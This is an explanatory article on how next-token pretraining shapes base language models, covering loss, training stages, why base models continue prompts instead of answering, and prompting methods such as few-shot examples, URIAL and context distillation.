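# How pretraining objectives shape what base language models do and what they encode

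## What a base language model is and how it is trained

A language model is a neural network that takes in a stretch of text and gives a probability to every possible next piece of it. Developers train a base language model only on this prediction task, usually with trillions of words from web pages, books, papers and code. A base model continues whatever text it receives, so it may respond to a question by answering it or by writing more questions like it. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude begin as base models, and developers then train them further to hold conversations and follow instructions.

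### Tokens, probabilities and the loss

Language models process text in pieces called tokens, which can be common words, parts of rarer words, or punctuation marks. Developers fix the vocabulary, the list of possible tokens, before training starts. The base model described in Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) has a vocabulary of 200,019 tokens. The network represents each token as a list of numbers called an embedding. According to CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, embeddings start out random and change during training until words of similar meaning tend to have similar numbers.

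A model of the next token is also a model of whole texts. For a text made of tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$, the rules of probability give

$$p(x_1,\dots,x_T)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}p(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}).$$

This is an exact identity, so a model that got every next-token probability right would also have the right probability for every sentence, letter and textbook. Each factor depends on everything earlier in the text, so predicting a single token can require information from much earlier. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka gives the examples of a verb ending that must agree with a distant noun and a technical explanation that relies on a definition from several paragraphs back.

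Training pushes down a single number, the loss:

$$L=-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln p(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}).$$

The loss $L$ is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that came next. It is also called cross-entropy or log-perplexity, and perplexity is $e^{L}$ when the logarithm is natural. Base-2 logarithms give the loss in bits, which connects it to data compression.

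Take the sentence "The kettle is boiling." and suppose a model gave its five tokens these invented probabilities:

| Token | Probability given the text before it | Negative logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| The | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| kettle | 0.004 | 5.52 |
| is | 0.20 | 1.61 |
| boiling | 0.25 | 1.39 |
| . | 0.50 | 0.69 |

The probabilities multiply to 0.00001, which is the probability the model assigned to the sentence. Their negative natural logarithms add up to 11.51, so the loss, averaged over the five tokens, is 2.30, and the perplexity is 10. This means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. A model that spread its probability evenly over Microsoft AI's vocabulary would have a perplexity of 200,019 and a loss of about 12.2.

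Nearly half of the total loss comes from "kettle", and no model could reduce that part by much, because nothing in "The" narrows down which noun follows. Some of the loss comes from uncertainty in the text itself and remains however good the model gets. Training can reduce other parts. For example, if the model had given "boiling" a probability of 0.5, the perplexity would have dropped to 8.7.

### What a training step compares

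CSET sums up training as "guessing, checking, and updating". The model assigns probabilities to possible next tokens, the training program compares them with the token that actually comes next in the document, and backpropagation computes how to adjust each parameter to make that token slightly more probable. Nobody has to label the text, because the correct answer is always the next token. During this phase, the model predicts from the real preceding text rather than its own earlier guesses, and one pass through the network scores every position at once.

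Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), illustrates the scale of training. Most companies publish little about their training data, but Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, published the data, the code and the intermediate versions of the model. Their larger model has 32 billion parameters. Its main training run covered 5.5 trillion tokens, in stretches of 8,192 tokens, with about 8 million tokens per update. That makes well over half a million updates, each based on comparing predicted text with actual text.

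No step in this process scores whether a statement is true or an output is helpful. If a document in the corpus says Sydney is the capital of Australia, the model's loss on that document falls when it gives "Sydney" a higher probability. Accurate statements outnumber such errors on most subjects, so favoring accurate statements often lowers the loss, but only because people have written them more often.

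Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025) argue in *Position* that training on carefully selected data, such as good textbooks, would not close this gap between predicting text and being right, because good textbooks contain wrong answers on purpose. In an earlier Olmo corpus, they found a passage that walks through a common mistake in supply-and-demand analysis and another that shows how a student might botch a problem in Bayesian inference. A low loss on those pages requires predicting the mistake. Their argument establishes what the training signal is, but not what a network has to work out internally to predict such a page well. A network that could tell the right solution from the botched one would have an advantage there.

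### Inside the network, and from probabilities to text

The network is, in nearly every current model, a transformer. It carries one vector for each token from layer to layer, the residual stream, which starts as the token's embedding. Each layer computes something from these vectors and adds the result to what is already there:

$$h_{\ell+1}=h_\ell+f_\ell(h_\ell).$$

In each layer, attention brings information from earlier tokens into each token's vector, and another part processes each vector separately. Layers add to the vector instead of replacing it, so a result from an early layer remains available to later layers unless one of them cancels it. After the last layer, the network converts the vector into one score per vocabulary entry and rescales the scores into probabilities. Microsoft AI's base model has 78 layers and a vector of 6,656 numbers for each token. Researchers who want to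 know what a model encodes about a text usually examine these vectors.

The model outputs a probability distribution over next tokens, and a separate program turns this into text. The program draws one token at random according to the probabilities, appends it, runs the model on the longer text and draws again. Most such programs have a temperature setting, $\tau$, which raises every probability to the power $1/\tau$ and rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose that after "The kettle is boiling" a model gives a full stop a probability of 0.5, and "over" and "and" 0.25 each. At temperature 1, the program uses those probabilities unchanged. At 0.5, the full stop rises to 0.67 and the other two fall to 0.17 each. Close to zero, the program picks the full stop almost every time. CSET notes that always taking the most likely token tends to produce formulaic or repetitive text.

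The same model can continue the same prompt in many different ways, so one continuation is weak evidence of what it predicts. Pretraining does not generate or score such continuations.

Developers join training documents end to end, with a special end-of-text token between them to mark where each one stops. The model learns to predict this token like any other, as probable after the signature on a letter and improbable in mid-sentence. The sampling program normally halts when it draws the token. A base model provides no other stopping signal, so it will continue a text that looks unfinished, up to whatever length limit the user has set.

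### Pretraining, mid-training and post-training

Everything so far describes pretraining, the first and by far the longest stage. Developers now usually follow it with mid-training, a shorter stage with the same next-token loss on selected data. For Olmo 3 the main run took up to 5.9 trillion tokens and mid-training 100 billion, with a very different mixture of text:

| Kind of text in Olmo 3 | Pretraining | Mid-training |
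|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 76.1% | 27.4% |
| Academic documents | 14.5% | 5.0% |
| Code | 6.9% | 20.0% |
| Mathematics | 2.6% | 19.2% |
| Questions with answers | none added | 13.9% |
| Worked reasoning ("thinking traces") | none added | 8.3% |
| Instructions with responses | none added | 6.1% |

Training on a further 50 or 100 billion tokens, depending on model size, then extended the length of text the model can handle from 8,192 tokens to 65,536. Ai2 released the result of these three steps as Olmo 3 Base.

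Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. It generally starts with supervised finetuning on example requests and good responses. The loss is still next-token prediction, but as Chan and colleagues point out, the examples come in a fixed chat format with special markers for the two speakers, and only the response tokens count towards the loss. Next, preference tuning uses pairs of responses to the same prompt and widens the gap between the probability of the preferred response and that of the rejected one. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes responses and a program scores them, for instance by checking the answer to a mathematics problem. This is the first stage in which the score depends on whether the model's own output was right or wanted. Ettinger and colleagues spent 56 days on the first version of their 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, about 47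 of them on the base model and 9 on post-training.

### Why "base model" is a blurred label

A base model, simply defined, is one that has had pretraining but no post-training. This definition is hard to apply to models that have had mid-training. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that mid-training has no standard definition and defines it as any phase between pretraining and post-training. Chan and colleagues count it as part of pretraining and describe its data as higher-quality unlabelled text, often mathematics or code.

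Olmo 3 fits that description only in part. Questions with answers, reasoning traces and instructions made up 28 percent of its mid-training data, slightly more than web pages. Language models wrote much of this material. About 1.1 billion tokens came from Tülu 3, a collection of instructions and responses made for supervised finetuning, so Olmo 3 Base was trained on post-training data with the ordinary next-token loss before post-training began.

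A base model can pick up chat formatting from its training text. When Ettinger and colleagues left the special chat markers in the Tülu 3 text, the resulting base model wrote those markers into its own output, and its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 49 to 0. The score fell mostly because the scoring program could not find the model's answers. When the same chat layout was written in ordinary words, the score was 46. For the final mix, they separated the turns with blank lines so that the dialogues look like any other text.

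In a matched comparison, adding instructions and reasoning traces to the training mix raised Olmo's average on base-model benchmarks from 48.8 to 50.7 and its mathematics score from 43.1 to 48.7. These gains give developers a reason to include such data, though some of the improvement may come from practice with the question format that most of the benchmarks use.

Chatbot conversations indirectly influenced even Olmo's first training stage. Ettinger and colleagues excluded chat and question-answer datasets from that stage, but they ranked web pages with a classifier whose examples of good text included UltraChat and WildChat, two collections of chatbot conversations. The best-ranked pages could appear in the training data up to seven times.

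Other developers have made different choices about what to include in pretraining. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) includes synthetic finetuning-style data in pretraining itself. Microsoft AI used no text generated by language models in pretraining and tried to filter such text out of the data it collected. Even so, according to a talk by Arcee AI's head of pretraining, *The Base Model is Dead* (Singh, 2026), web text made up only 15 percent of Microsoft AI's mixture, compared with about 85 percent for GPT-3 in 2020. Singh finds the usual names for the stages "muddy" and would rather divide training into next-token prediction and reinforcement learning. That division is cleaner, but it groups supervised finetuning on assistant dialogues with pretraining on Wikipedia, so it doesn't help identify what a model learned before it was trained on those dialogues.

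Arcee AI released two base models from one training run. *Trinity-Large-TrueBase* is a copy of the model after 10 trillion tokens, with no instruction data, and the ordinary base model is the same network after 17 trillion tokens and mid-training. The company says that most base releases include instruction data. TrueBase may still have been trained on text written by language models. According to Arcee AI's *Trinity Large*, more than 8 trillion synthetic tokens, mostly rephrasings of existing text, went into making the 17-trillion-token dataset. Only 7 trillion tokens came after the TrueBase copy, so if all the synthetic text was used, TrueBase was trained on at least a trillion tokens of it.

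Older base models are less likely to have been trained on other models' output. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) treats OpenAI's davinci-002 as relatively clean and compares it to "pre-nuclear steel", metal made before atomic testing, because nobody can rule out such training for newer base models such as Llama. However, davinci-002 is a much weaker model. Open releases offer another way to avoid the problem. Ai2 published the Olmo 3 checkpoints from before mid-training, and its *Introducing Olmicro* (November 2026) adds five small base models, the largest with 2.7 billion parameters, also with their intermediate checkpoints.

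## Why a base model continues a prompt instead of answering it

Continuing a prompt $x$ means drawing a text $y$ from the model's distribution $p(y\mid x)$ over what could come next. Answering is narrower. Let $A(x)$ be the set of continuations that address the question in $x$, rightly or wrongly. The chance of getting an answer is then

$$P(\text{answer}\mid x)=\sum_{y\in A(x)}p(y\mid x).$$

For the prompt "How long do hens live?", the continuations "Five to ten years" and "About forty years" both belong to $A(x)$, the set of continuations that answer the prompt, although only the first is correct. "How many eggs does a hen lay?" does not belong to $A(x)$. A base model produces an answer by the same process as any other continuation. Chat models also sample from $p(y\mid x)$, but post-training has moved most of the probability into $A(x)$.

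### One prompt, many kinds of document

The same words can turn up in many kinds of document, and what usually follows them depends on the kind. If $d$ stands for a kind of document, the rules of probability give

$$p(y\mid x)=\sum_d p(d\mid x)\,p(y\mid x,d),\qquad p(d\mid x)=\frac{p(x\mid d)\,p(d)}{\sum_{d'}p(x\mid d')\,p(d')}.$$

Here $p(d)$ is the share of documents of kind $d$, and $p(x\mid d)$ is the chance that such a document opens with the words of the prompt. Together they determine the weight $p(d\mid x)$. The formula is an identity for the training corpus, however one sorts the documents. A model with a low loss must approximate the same probabilities, whether or not anything inside the network corresponds to $d$.

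Suppose that only three kinds of document could open with the question about hens. All the numbers below are invented.

| Kind of document | Share of documents | Chance of opening with the question | Weight given the question | Chance that an answer comes next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiz list, answers at the back | 10% | 10 in a million | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| FAQ page | 10% | 6 in a million | 0.30 | 0.90 |
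| Forum post | 80% | 0.5 in a million | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Forum posts are by far the most common, but they rarely open with a bare question, so they get the smallest weight. The chance of an answer is 0.50 × 0.05 + 0.30 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.20, or about 0.34. The other two-thirds of the time, the model writes something else, such as the next quiz question or a paragraph about a six-year-old hen that has stopped laying.

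Because the model conditions on its own earlier tokens, what it samples early on can largely determine which type of document it continues. Suppose a second question comes next in 90 percent of quiz lists, 2 percent of FAQ pages and 10 percent of forum posts. If the model writes a second question, the weight of the quiz list rises from 0.50 to about 0.95, and a third question becomes very likely.

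Now add "Answer:" on a new line after the original question:

| Kind of document | Chance that "Answer:" follows the question | New weight | Chance that an answer comes next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiz list, answers at the back | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| FAQ page | 0.30 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| Forum post | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.80 |

The label "Answer:" raises the chance of an answer to about 0.98 in two ways. It shifts the weights towards FAQ pages, which alone would have raised the chance to 0.80. It also makes an answer likely in every kind of document, since something has to follow the label, and that alone would have raised the chance to 0.91. The success of such labels is therefore weak evidence that models sort prompts by kind of document.

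*Prompt Programming for Large Language Models* (2021) makes the same point about authors, describing a model's output distribution as "the distribution over the ways any person could continue that prompt" rather than the way one particular person would. In the paper's example, when a loosely worded prompt asks for a translation of a French sentence, the model's most common failure is to write another French sentence. The paper advises writing prompts that both fit the wanted continuation and rule out unwanted ones.

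### What GPT-3 wrote

OpenAI's GPT-3, a base model with 175 billion parameters, made this behaviour widely known. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, lists the pretraining objective among the model's limitations, because users have to turn each task into a prediction problem, whereas a virtual assistant "might be better thought of as taking goal-directed actions".

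Two years later, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, put it more strongly. Predicting the next token of a web page, they wrote, "is different from the objective 'follow the user's instructions helpfully and safely'", and they called the prediction objective misaligned for that reason. Their paper describes InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that they post-trained on human demonstrations and preferences, and it prints outputs from both models. These are some of GPT-3's:

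| Prompt | What GPT-3 wrote next |
|---|---|
| A request, in French, for a short story about a time-travelling frog | Three more story assignments in French |
| A question about the purpose of a list in a piece of code | Four multiple-choice options, lettered A to D |
| "Why is it important to eat socks after meditating?" | Another question with an answer, then a third question with an answer |
| A definition of "serendipity" and a request to use it in a sentence | Three new definitions, each with the same request |
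| An instruction to make a shopping list, then a recipe | The next step of the recipe |
| An instruction to pull two bullet points from a news story, then the story | More of the news story, with a quotation from an economist |
| A question about how to steal from a grocery store | Four more questions, on subjects from car payments to murder |

Each output would fit in an ordinary document, such as a page of writing exercises, a programming test or a newspaper. But the table doesn't show how often GPT-3 responded this way. Ouyang and colleagues chose several of these prompts to illustrate particular behaviours, though they did not select among the outputs. They give a frequency only for the question about code, which GPT-3 answered about half the time.

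GPT-3 also answered some prompts in their paper without extra cues. Given an obituary of the judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg followed by three numbered questions, it wrote three numbered answers. The order of the parts probably matters. The obituary prompt ends with questions, as a reading exercise does, while the recipe and unemployment prompts put the instructions first and end partway through a recipe and a news report.

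### What newer base models write

Much larger training runs have not removed the behaviour. Cheng, Tian and Xu (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance*, call it a "completion trap". In one prompt, they ask for a creative solution to the problems of Clara, a student with a part-time job and a heavy course load. Gemma-3-12B, a base model that Google released in 2025, added a marking rule offering "partial credit for good ideas that might just work". Meta's Llama-3.1-8B added another question about what Clara should do. Alibaba's Qwen3-8B wrote a line about enticing donors.

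Base models differ greatly in how often they answer a question. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave several base models 500 competition mathematics questions with no surrounding text, and had another model judge whether each output tried to answer the question or continued it. The Qwen2.5 models tried to answer every time. DeepSeek-V3-Base did so least often, and the researchers call it "a nearly pure base model". They suspect that Alibaba trained the Qwen2.5 models on questions joined directly to their answers. In the formula, such a corpus has a larger share $p(d)$ of documents in which an answer follows a bare question.

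This reading also fits the mixed results of a template that introduces a conversation between a user and an assistant, because the same words can indicate different kinds of document in different corpora. The template made the DeepSeek and Llama models more likely to answer, but with it, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average score on five mathematics benchmarks fell from 38 percent to zero.

Even when a prompt makes an explicit request, a base model may finish the user's last sentence before it responds to the request. Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, tested the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. They prompted the model to solve each problem step by step and to put the answer on its own line after "Answer:". The last sentence of the prompt had no full stop. Half of the model's correct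 responses began with a full stop and a blank line, compared with 14 percent of its incorrect responses.

After a line break, the model gave "Answer" a probability of 29 percent and "Problem" 24 percent. In one example, a response that opened with "Answer" gave only a number, 1002, when the right answer was 1251. Responses that opened with "Problem" were correct only 6 percent of the time. One restated the task and listed the steps of a "fine-grained rationale" but never calculated anything.

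### Extra questions, extra turns, stopping and drift

A base model adds extra questions because its training text includes lists, exercises and FAQ pages, where one question follows another. Dialogue transcripts have a similar effect because they contain both speakers, so after the model writes a reply, the most likely next text is the other person's next line. In its response to the question about socks, GPT-3 wrote both the questions and the answers in this way. The end-of-text token doesn't prevent this, because most transcripts continue after a single reply. Wang and colleagues' program cut off the output whenever the model began a new block headed "Problem:".

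Running on without end is rarer than this might suggest. Cheng and colleagues sampled 100 continuations for each of 100 prompts in four kinds of task and recorded how many reached a limit of 4,000 tokens:

| Model | Base version, range across the four tasks | Post-trained version, highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.05% to 3.1% | 0.04% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.0% to 3.3% | 0.12% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.4% to 4.3% | 0% |

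These rates count only continuations that never ended, so they exclude cases where a model answers, adds five questions of its own and then stops. Base models can also stop too soon. When a coding prompt ended with the marks that close a block of code, the base models often wrote nothing, presumably because documents often end there. The researchers had to delete the marks to get any code.

Topic drift has a similar origin. When asked what causes the "anxiety lump" people feel in their chests, GPT-3 began to answer but then drifted into a general health article, with headings and a list of causes that included car accidents and job loss. The GPT-3 paper reports that long samples sometimes repeated themselves, lost coherence or contained passages unrelated to the text before them. In newer base models, Cheng and colleagues found that a model's longer continuations tended to be more predictable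 per token than its shorter ones, which they interpret as a sign of redundancy. On mathematics problems, the rank correlation between length and uncertainty per token ranged from −0.19 to −0.56 in the base models and from 0.04 to 0.15 in the post-trained ones.

### Testing the document explanation

A better test than "Answer:" would change what kind of document the prompt appears to be, without asking for anything. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) comes close. The researchers put each document's web address before its text for the first 90 percent of pretraining, then left the addresses out. Putting an invented address, factquizmaster.com, before a prompt raised the trained model's accuracy on commonsense questions by 6 percentage points, and using wikipedia.org made toxic output several times rarer, though neither address contains an instruction. But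 the gain on questions is modest, and ordinary base models are not trained this way.

A model trained without document labels has to infer the kind of document from the text itself. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) suggests that models get better at this because training requires it. In experiments with artificial languages, models trained on labeled documents were worse at inferring a text's hidden properties from a short prompt.

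In Olmo 3's mid-training data, "Okay" opens 83 percent of the synthetic reasoning traces. When Wang and colleagues started the model's responses with a full stop, a blank line and "Okay", its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 42 to 78 percent. They then edited the training data and repeated part of the mid-training from an earlier checkpoint.

In one version of the training text, they replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout. A model trained on this version had 37 percent accuracy with "Chicken" as the opening, compared with 2 percent for a model trained on the unaltered text. On one problem, the model trained on unaltered text responded to that opening by making up a new problem about chicken nuggets. In a second version, they also replaced the label "Question:" with "Okay," in short question-and-answer documents. A model trained on this version responded to the opening "Okay" by writing a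 question, and its accuracy was 0.2 percent, compared with 38 percent before the second edit. Whether the model solved a problem or wrote a new one therefore depended on the kind of documents in which the opening word had appeared during training.

Another of their experiments suggests that the model has learned more than which words follow "Okay", which would be a simpler explanation of this result. When they inserted "Okay" at the start of the first or second paragraph of a response, accuracy was about 70 percent. At the third to sixth paragraphs it was between 23 and 30 percent, below the 38 percent with no insertion. Knowing which words follow "Okay" should help equally anywhere in the response. If the model is inferring what kind of document it is continuing, a single word should matter less after several paragraphs have suggested a different kind.

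The researchers also compared the network's internal vectors during these responses with its vectors for training documents. After "Okay", the nearest matches shifted towards reasoning traces, and after "Answer", towards short question-and-answer texts. This is a correlation, and matching the right sort of document did not guarantee a good solution. The effect of openings also depends on the model. The researchers found no opening that helped Llama-3.1-8B, and Olmo's many near-identical reasoning traces may make it an unusually clear case.

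### Unable, unaware or merely unlikely

When a base model doesn't answer a prompt, it may be unable to produce the answer, it may not identify the text as a request, or it may be able to answer but give the answer a low probability. These cases look the same in a single output, so distinguishing them requires repeated sampling or a different prompt.

Inability explains only some failures. On MATH-500, a single attempt by the Olmo base model was right 42 percent of the time, but 16 attempts included at least one right answer for 94 percent of the problems. Lucky guesses could account for part of the 94 percent, since many answers in such contests are small whole numbers. But the model also scored 78 percent on single attempts with "Okay" as the opening, and guessing can't explain that gain because the word contains no mathematics. On AIME 2024, a harder contest, 16 attempts included a right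 answer for only 52 percent of the problems without the opening and 57 percent with it, so many of the remaining problems were probably beyond the model.

GPT-3's failures were not mainly due to its size or missing knowledge. It scored 64.3 percent on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, with no worked examples in the prompt. Ouyang and colleagues found that people preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which had more than 100 times as many. Some of GPT-3's answers were plainly wrong, such as its statement that a pumpkin is a strong magnet, but Ouyang and colleagues warn that these samples understate what GPT-3 could do because the prompts did not put it into a question-answering mode.

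Base models also appear to recognize questions. GPT-3 followed the question about code with four options that would make sense only after a question, and it followed the French assignment with more assignments of the same type. But a bare question contains no sign that someone is waiting for the answer. Outputs alone can't show whether a network represents being addressed, so answering that requires studies of its internals.

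The remaining explanation, that base models give useful openings a low probability, has the most direct support. The Olmo base model gave its most useful opening a probability of 0.14. After reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, that probability rose to 0.65, and accuracy with no fixed opening was 75 percent, slightly below the base model's accuracy when given that opening. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) similarly describes InstructGPT's post-training as a process that "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had and that used less than 2 percent of the compute and data of pretraining.

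However, "low probability" can mean either that a model rarely attempts an answer or that its attempts are more often hasty guesses than careful solutions. Liu and colleagues measured the first problem, which the document mixture explains directly. The Olmo results are mostly about the second. The mixture explains this too, but only if short answer keys and long worked solutions count as different kinds of document.

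### Lapses after post-training

Post-trained models sometimes seem to revert to continuing the prompt, though the evidence is mostly anecdotal. When asked for the shopping list, InstructGPT wrote the recipe's missing baking step before listing ingredients. The version of Olmo post-trained with reinforcement learning alone began one response with "tag, in" and some stray symbols, as if to finish the last sentence of the prompt, before it solved the problem correctly.

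Chatbot users tell similar stories. In one, a chatbot summarising a forum thread wrote "many of you", as though it were posting to the thread. In others, chatbots were given altered versions of an old riddle and still gave the original answer, that the surgeon is the boy's mother, though it no longer fit. A habit from pretraining would explain both, but so would post-training data that contains the same riddle or the same way of addressing readers. A single transcript isn't enough to tell which is the cause. People also share strange outputs far more often than ordinary ones, so these stories don't show how common the behaviour is.

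Post-trained models can make the opposite error and reply to text they should continue. When Cheng and colleagues gave such models unfinished sentences to complete, some of the responses were comments on the scene, offers to elaborate or questions about what the user wanted.

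## How a base model can be made to answer

The mildest way to get answers out of a base model is to change the prompt, for example by adding "Answer:", and leave the weights alone. Few-shot prompting goes further by putting several solved cases of a task before the new one. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, give GPT-3 three lines: "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was". The most probable next word is "Polish". Without the first two lines, "a physicist" would fit just as well. Researchers call this in-context learning because the model's behaviour changes with the context while its weights stay fixed.

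### Prompts that set up an assistant

Few-shot prompting also works for conversation. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) put 14 invented conversations, about 4,600 words in all, before the user's message. The assistant in these conversations is always polite, helpful and accurate. Two of the researchers wrote them ad hoc, before anyone had built the tests for the model. When the model writes "Human:", the label for the next speaker, the program stops it.

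They tried the prompt on models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters. On about 200 pairs of responses, models given the prompt were more likely to score the better response higher, and scores rose more steeply with model size. Harmlessness scores also improved, although none of the prompt's 14 conversations shows the assistant refusing anything. The models seem to have picked up a general kind of speaker from the examples. The persona selection model, covered later, develops this idea. With the prompt, small models did worse on Python tests, while the two largest did better.

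Askell and colleagues expected prompting to have limits because a prompted model may only imitate some blend of its training text. It might therefore imply that, like a human assistant, it can book a flight.

*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) introduces URIAL, a method that puts a description of a helpful and honest assistant and the same three example questions and answers before every request, 1,011 tokens in total. The example answers follow ChatGPT's style, with a friendly opening, a list and a short summary. OpenAI models graded the outputs from 1 to 5 on six qualities. Llama-2-7B averaged 2.90 with a simple template, 3.18 with plainly written examples and 4.33 with URIAL, so style mattered a lot. Meta's chat version of the model scored 4.47. With the 70-billion-parameter Llama-2, URIAL scored slightly higher than the chat version, 4.74 to 4.67.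 URIAL may have scored higher because the graders came from the same family as ChatGPT, whose style the examples copied.

The near-tie mostly disappeared when Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, tried more models on MT-Bench, a test in which each question has a follow-up and GPT-4 scores the replies from 1 to 10:

| Model | URIAL, first question | Post-trained, first question | URIAL, follow-up | Post-trained, follow-up |
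|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 |
| Llama-3-70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

Base models prompted with URIAL handle follow-ups poorly, partly because its examples contain none. Adding second turns to the examples raised Llama-3.1-8B's follow-up score from 5.31 to 6.44. Adding many more examples had limited benefit, and scores levelled off after 10 to 30.

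Zhao and colleagues also found that much of the base model's performance depended on the sampling settings. Lin and colleagues always took the most likely token and penalised repetition. With those settings and no examples, the Mistral-7B-v0.2 base model scored 6.61 on first questions, against 7.00 with URIAL. The prompt therefore added only 0.39 points, and this model's most likely continuation was often a usable answer, even though random sampling at temperature 1 could produce a worse one.

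### In-context learning as inference about the document

Xie and colleagues offer an explanation for why examples in a prompt work even though nobody trained the model to learn from them. They extend the document mixture described earlier, replacing the kind of document with a hidden "concept" $\theta$, such as the usual order of facts in a short biography. Each example in the prompt $x$ shifts the weights $p(\theta\mid x)$ according to Bayes' rule. Suppose "German" has a probability of 0.4 after "Albert Einstein was" on pages that give a nationality there, and 0.1 on pages that give an occupation. The example "Albert Einstein was German" then multiplies the odds in favour of nationality by 4. If occupation pages start out ten times as common and every example is equally strong evidence, two examples bring the odds to 1.6 to 1 and five bring them to about 100 to 1.

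Real prompts don't read like ordinary documents, though. The prompt jumps from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", where a biography would go on from nationality to occupation. Xie and colleagues proved that the model's top answer still converges on the best possible one, provided that the information each example gives about the task outweighs the distortion from these unnatural joins. The proof assumes that the training documents come from a mixture of hidden Markov models (simple random processes that move between unseen states and emit tokens) and that the network has learned their distribution perfectly. Small networks trained on artificial text of this kind did learn in context, and the hidden concepts were crucial to that. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) points out that these results do not amount to a theorem about arbitrary prompts in natural language.

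Experiments with wrong labels can test this account, but their results are mixed. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022) replaced the labels in few-shot examples with random ones and found that accuracy on classification and multiple-choice tasks barely fell. This makes sense if the examples mainly serve to identify the task, since random labels still show the format and the range of possible answers. But *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) reversed the labels consistently, and large models followed the reversed labels, scoring well below 50 percent against the true ones. Small models mostly ignored the reversal, a failure that *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) also reports. Both results fit the account if documents with reversed labels are rare and larger models make better use of evidence for rare things, but because the account can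 be made to fit either result so easily, it didn't predict either of them.

Chat prompts are more sensitive to mismatches. Zhao and colleagues rearranged URIAL's three examples and recorded the score on first questions:

| Examples in the prompt | Mistral-7B-v0.2 | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.52 | 6.25 |
| Questions only | 5.90 | 4.48 |
| Answers only | 6.94 | 6.83 |
| Each answer under the wrong question | 5.04 | 5.69 |
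| Questions with their own answers | 6.99 | 6.95 |

This is roughly what the document account predicts. A page of questions continues with more questions, and a page of questions with mismatched answers continues with more mismatches. Answers alone did almost as well as complete examples, so the model needed little help connecting questions with answers.

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, looked for a prediction that could fail. Suppose a model has seen 50 tosses of a biased coin. If it is only estimating the bias, its average forecast should be the same for the 51st toss and the 75th, because tosses that it makes up in between are not new evidence:

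$$p(z_{n+1}=z\mid z_1,\dots,z_n)=p(z_{n+k}=z\mid z_1,\dots,z_n).$$

The researchers tested whether in-context learning is Bayesian in Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and several GPT models. On coin tosses, most models passed when the test covered 25 further tosses, with GPT-4 the main exception, but deviations were more frequent when it covered 100. On numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model in the main comparison except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. The researchers concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian.

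This conclusion is too strong for the document account. The test assumes that the data come from one unchanging coin, but a document can change subject after 80 tosses, and a model that allowed for this could fail the test while still following Bayes' rule. Two of the models had also been post-trained, which Falck and colleagues suggest may explain why those models did worse than GPT-3 on the coins. The results do show that these models don't reliably carry out textbook estimation, even in very simple cases.

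Small transformers come closer to the theory. In *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) trained networks from scratch on sequences from a fixed set of tasks, such as drawing coloured balls from urns with different mixtures. The networks moved between two Bayesian strategies. One treats the urn as one of those in the training set, and the other allows for any mixture. Training on more urns moved the networks towards the general strategy, but with a medium-sized set, longer training moved them back towards the memorised urns. A formula that weighed each strategy's loss against its complexity predicted the networks' outputs almost perfectly. So even where Bayesian inference describes a network well, the range of possibilities it infers over depends on the training data and the length of training.

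### How little finetuning is enough

Prompting and finetuning on the same text do different things. Askell and colleagues illustrate this with the numbers 1 to 63. A model with that list in its prompt gives a very high probability to 64 coming next. A model finetuned on the list doesn't expect 64 at the start of a new text; it has become more likely to produce text like the list. To get the first effect without a long prompt, they used "context distillation", which trains a copy of the model, with no prompt, to match the predictions of the original with the prompt. If $C$ is the prompt and $p_0$ the original model, the loss is

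$$L(\theta)=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_0(X\mid C)\,\|\,p_\theta(X)\big),$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far apart the two distributions are. The copy behaved much like the prompted model, though human testers preferred the prompted one about 53 percent of the time.

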